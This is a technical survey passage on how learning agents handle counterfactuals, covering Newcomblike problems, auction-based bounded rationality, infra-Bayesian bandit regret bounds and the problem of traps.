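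In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski hoped someone could prove that such an agent tries everything except what it considers too dangerous, but he did not give a proof. He expected one to require sufficiently informative feedback about how well the agent is doing, and an assumption about traps, for example that there are none and the agent is nearly certain of this. For the permissive version of CDT, he thought the proof would probably have to exclude Newcomblike problems as well.

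In some environments, an action has a worse outcome when the agent takes it as an experiment. Suppose an agent gets 0 for staying at home and 10 for crossing a bridge, unless it crosses as an experiment, in which case a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets −10. An agent that initially values crossing at 1 crosses, gets 10 and raises its estimate. An agent that initially values crossing at −1 crosses only to experiment, so it gets −10 each time and lowers its estimate. The second agent has this problem whether it explores at random or deliberately gives up expected reward for information, as long as the troll can tell that it is experimenting.

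A good method shouldn't depend on starting with a lucky prior, but no method can succeed against every troll. Demski describes a harsher troll that also punishes any agent that crosses without a record of successful crossings. No agent can acquire such a record, so all agents do equally badly, and failing to cross this troll's bridge isn't evidence of faulty reasoning.

### Why ordinary learners take both boxes

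A harmless experiment can still measure the wrong thing. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a self-driving car that chooses at random each day between a careful and an aggressive style. Other drivers don't know which style it has chosen, so they treat it the same every day, and the careful days presumably go better. But if the manufacturer sells many cars that always drive carefully, other drivers may learn this and cut them off. The experiment didn't measure the effect of being known to drive carefully.

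Bell and colleagues studied learners that estimate each action's value from the rewards it has brought. Over time, these learners choose the action with the highest estimated value more and more often, though they may keep trying the others. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor knows the learner's policy, meaning the probability with which it takes one box, but not which action the learner then draws at random. If that probability is p, one-boxing pays 10p on average and two-boxing pays 10p + 5. The policy therefore earns 5 + 5p on average, which is highest when the learner always takes one box and earns 10.

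A learner that keeps exploring can't settle on that policy. At p = 0.99, one-boxing pays an average of 9.9, while two-boxing, which the learner rarely tries, averages 14.9. The learner therefore takes both boxes more often, and the predictor fills the large box less often. Both averages fall, but two-boxing stays 5 ahead. The only policy the learner can settle on is taking both boxes, which earns 5.

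More generally, Bell and colleagues prove that such a learner can settle only on a ratifiable policy. A policy is ratifiable if, given that the agent follows it, no action would yield more reward than the ones it takes. The proof assumes that the learner's value estimates become accurate if its policy settles, and that it eventually almost always chooses the action with the highest estimated value. The learner can therefore estimate the value of every action correctly and still have a policy that is far from the best. This is because each estimate describes the effect of changing one action while the policy stays the same, but which policy is best depends on the effect of changing the policy itself.

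A learner that explores only finitely often can keep one-boxing, because it may never find out that two-boxing would yield more. This ignorance helps it only if its early trials happened to lead it to one-box. The result also depends on the predictor not knowing the random draw. If the predictor foresees every action, including the experiments, one-boxing yields 10 and two-boxing yields 5, and an ordinary learner can discover this by trying both.

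Some learners never settle on a policy. In Death in Damascus, an agent chooses between Damascus and Aleppo, and Death goes to the city where he predicts the agent will be. The only ratifiable policy is to choose each city with probability 1/2. But a learner that picks the higher-valued city except for occasional experiments never chooses with even odds, so its policy keeps changing. A learner whose probabilities depend smoothly on its values often does better. If death in Aleppo is only half as bad as in Damascus, such a learner usually finds the best policy, which is to go to Aleppo with probability 2/3, as long as it reduces its experiments slowly enough. Bell and colleagues also constructed a problem with three actions in which even this kind of learner can't settle.

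One possible solution is to assign values to whole policies. Earlier researchers have shown that learners that do this come to follow the best policy among those they consider. This is hard in practice because there are many more policies than actions, and trying a policy that chooses at random takes many rounds.

### Hypotheses that have to keep their promises

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) assigns no rewards to untaken actions. An agent faces an endless series of decisions and receives a reward between 0 and 1 for each. It considers a list of hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and predicts the reward for taking it. For each decision, the agent chooses an option and estimates only that option's reward.

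The agent's estimates must not exceed its actual rewards on average in the long run. If a hypothesis keeps predicting a higher reward than the agent estimates, the agent must also keep testing it by taking the action it recommends. The agent may go on rejecting the hypothesis only if the total shortfall between predicted and actual rewards in these tests grows without limit.

Oesterheld and colleagues show how to build such an agent with an auction:

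1. Give every hypothesis a small allowance in each round.
2. Let each hypothesis bid the reward it promises, or all the money it has if that is less.
3. Follow the recommendation of the highest bidder, and use its bid as the agent's estimate.
4. Charge the winner its bid and pay it the reward that the agent receives.

In one version, the allowance for the ith hypothesis in round n is 1/(n × i²). Each hypothesis receives an unlimited total over time, so it can always bid again after a run of bad luck. But the average allowance per round shrinks towards zero. After 1,000 rounds, the allowances for all hypotheses total at most 12.4, and the agent's estimates can exceed its rewards by at most that total, or about 0.012 per round.

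This agent takes one box in Demski's repeated problem. (Amounts here are in dollars instead of on a scale from 0 to 1.) A hypothesis that recommends one box and promises $10 receives $10 whenever it wins, so it never loses money, and eventually it can always afford to bid $10. A hypothesis that recommends both boxes and promises $11 has to bid more than $10 to beat it, and then receives only $1. It quickly runs out of money and can win again only after saving up its shrinking allowance. The agent therefore takes one box in nearly every round. The physical hypothesis survived in Demski's market because nobody could check what two-boxing would have paid. Here, when a hypothesis that promises $11 for two-boxing wins, the agent takes both boxes, which tests the promise.

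The result follows from a general theorem. If some option pays at least a certain amount whenever the agent takes it, and the agent can easily identify both the option and the amount, the agent's average reward will eventually be at least that high. The theorem doesn't cover Bell and colleagues' learners because they choose at random, so one-boxing may pay nothing when they take it. The auction can run without chance, in which case a predictor that knows the program can foresee each choice and one-boxing reliably pays the full amount.

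The agent also learns to bet sensibly on mathematics. Suppose it repeatedly chooses between a known payment and a bet that pays 1 if some distant binary digit of pi is 1. If the digits are unpredictable for anyone with its computing power, it learns to take the bet when the known payment is below 1/2 and refuse it when the payment is above 1/2. As with logical inductors, this holds only in the long run, and the theory allows any choice on a particular digit.

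Researchers on bandits usually judge a learner by its regret, the shortfall from what the best alternative would have earned. Oesterheld and colleagues show that this can be a bad standard in a Newcomblike problem. Suppose an agent takes option 1 with probability p. Option 1 pays 1/4 + p/2 on average, and option 2 pays p/4 more. Always taking option 1 earns 3/4 but has a regret of 1/4 each time, because option 2 would have paid 1. Always taking option 2 earns only 1/4 but has no regret, because option 1 would have paid the same. An agent that minimized regret would choose the policy that earns the least. A causal decision theorist could reply that taking option 2 is still rational, as she would say about taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

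Two agents that meet the theory's standard can settle on mutual cooperation in a Prisoner's Dilemma, or on many other patterns of play. The theory guarantees only that each will average at least the payoff for mutual defection. An agent must have slightly more computing power than its hypotheses. Otherwise, a hypothesis could predict the agent's choice, recommend a different one and promise the maximum reward for it, and the agent would never test that hypothesis.

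Traps are a more serious problem. The theory concerns only the reward for the current decision, and the agent must keep testing any hypothesis that keeps predicting a higher reward than the agent itself estimates. If a hypothesis predicts the maximum reward for pressing a button that destroys the world, the agent will eventually press it. The auction allows a test only when the hypothesis can pay for it from its allowance, but the allowance doesn't depend on how much harm the test could cause.

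### Guarantees from partial hypotheses

A learner may also face a world that none of its hypotheses fully describes. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) gives an example with two players, Alice and Bob, who each assume that the other is using a strategy from a certain list. The best way to learn about the strategies on that list may not be on it, and if Alice learns that way, Bob faces a strategy he had not considered. Adding it to the list may require a more powerful learner, which may also be missing from the list. Finding a broad and natural list that contains its own learner is an open problem.

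Infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy and Diffractor introduced in 2020, addresses this with hypotheses that describe only part of the world. For each action, a hypothesis gives a set of probability distributions over results. The true distribution can be any member of the set and can change from round to round. As in Kosoy's approach to physics, the agent judges each action by the worst expected result in its set. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a machine whose first arm pays 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 and whose second arm pays 1 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. The worst expected results are 0.3 and 0.4, so the agent pulls the second arm. It does so even after a long run of better results from the first arm, because an adversary might be arranging those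 results to lure it.

The agent can still learn which hypothesis is true. Suppose another hypothesis says that the first arm's average reward is always at least 0.6. The agent can try the first arm, stay with it while the average is that high, and return to the second arm if the average falls clearly short. It doesn't have to know what reward the first arm would have given in rounds when the agent pulled the second.

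*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) defines regret for this setting as the best guaranteed average reward under the true hypothesis, multiplied by the number of rounds, minus the agent's total reward. Kosoy proved that, for a large class of problems, an agent can keep regret from growing faster than the square root of the number of rounds. If the guaranteed average is 0.4, such an agent will average at least about 0.39 over 10,000 rounds, ignoring constant factors, which may be large.

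*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) extended the theory to many other kinds of decision, including tasks in which the agent acts for several steps and then starts over. It determined which sets of hypotheses allow regret to grow no faster than the number of rounds raised to some fixed power less than one. For multi-step tasks with a limited number of states, it improved the best known rate from the two-thirds power of the number of attempts to the square root. But it did not show that the method can run in a reasonable time.

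Kosoy and Pathak give an efficient method for a narrower class of problems. The arms and results are points in a ball, and each hypothesis consists of linear equations linking them. The learner starts with a small set of results it considers possible and chooses the arm whose worst result in that set is best. If the average result falls outside the set, the learner enlarges the set to include it. The learner starts too optimistic and becomes more cautious only when something goes wrong, so it never has to learn about dangers that do not arise. The number of enlargements grows only logarithmically, and regret grows roughly as the square root of the number of rounds.

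Small changes make the problem intractable, meaning that a fast method for it would also solve many famous problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. This happens if the results form a simplex, the higher-dimensional version of a triangle, instead of a ball. In another case, the best arm is easy to find once the true hypothesis is known, but learning the hypothesis is still intractable. Kosoy and Pathak released the work as a preprint in October 2026. They report that the AI model GPT-6 Astra improved their bound from the two-thirds power to the square root, and that AI models drafted the appendix proofs from the researchers' notes.

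These guarantees don't protect an agent from traps. A true hypothesis has to cover every round, whatever the agent did earlier. If pulling one arm could reduce all later payoffs to zero, the hypothesis would have to allow for zero from every arm, and its guaranteed average would be zero. An agent that pulled that arm would still have no regret by this measure. The guarantee is useful only when mistakes don't permanently lower what the agent can earn.

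They also don't solve Bell and colleagues' version of Newcomb's problem. An agent that always took one box would be in a world where one-boxing pays 10 and two-boxing would pay 15. If one of its hypotheses described exactly these payoffs, that hypothesis would be true, and the agent would have a regret of 5 in every round. It therefore couldn't meet the standard by always taking one box, even though that policy earns the most. This difficulty doesn't arise if the agent chooses between whole policies and the predictor responds to the one it chooses.

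Aryal and colleagues tested this kind of policy-choosing agent with $1 in the small box and either $10 or nothing in the large one. The agent took only the large box when the predictor's accuracy was above 55%, which is the best policy. However, they gave it the full table of payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn.

Their other main experiment did involve learning. One of two arms gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.7, and the other with probability 0.3. In risky worlds, the better arm also carried some chance of losing 1,000. A Bayesian agent that put the probability of a risky world at 1%, when it was 99%, suffered a catastrophe in 65% of runs. The infra-Bayesian agent did not assign a probability to the world being risky. It prepared for the worse case and suffered a catastrophe in 4% of runs. A Bayesian agent with the correct prior did equally well.

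When 99% of worlds were safe, this caution raised the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret to 39.6, compared with 0.4 for a Bayesian agent with the correct prior. So the infra-Bayesian agent depends less on a lucky prior about risk, but it does worse in worlds that turn out to be harmless. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that its regret still grows in proportion to the number of rounds. The experiment also tested large losses rather than traps, because the agent could switch arms after a catastrophe and keep earning.

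### Asking someone about the other action

*My Current Take on Counterfactuals* proposes that, for AI systems that learn from people, a person could supply some of the missing feedback. Nobody could comment on every untaken action, but a person could correct the system's counterfactual estimates that seem badly wrong. Someone who knows that a button is a trap could also warn the system before it presses the button. Demski notes that people are not very good at giving numerical rewards and are worse at judging everything that would follow from an action. He would like a theory in which a person's early answers can be wrong and improve with further thought.

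The agent would also depend on how that person thinks about counterfactuals. Oesterheld (2019) studied agents that try to get a high score from an overseer, and found that such an agent is guided by both its own decision theory and the one the overseer uses to calculate the score. For example, if an agent takes one box and gets $10, an overseer who reasons causally will tell it that it could have had $11.
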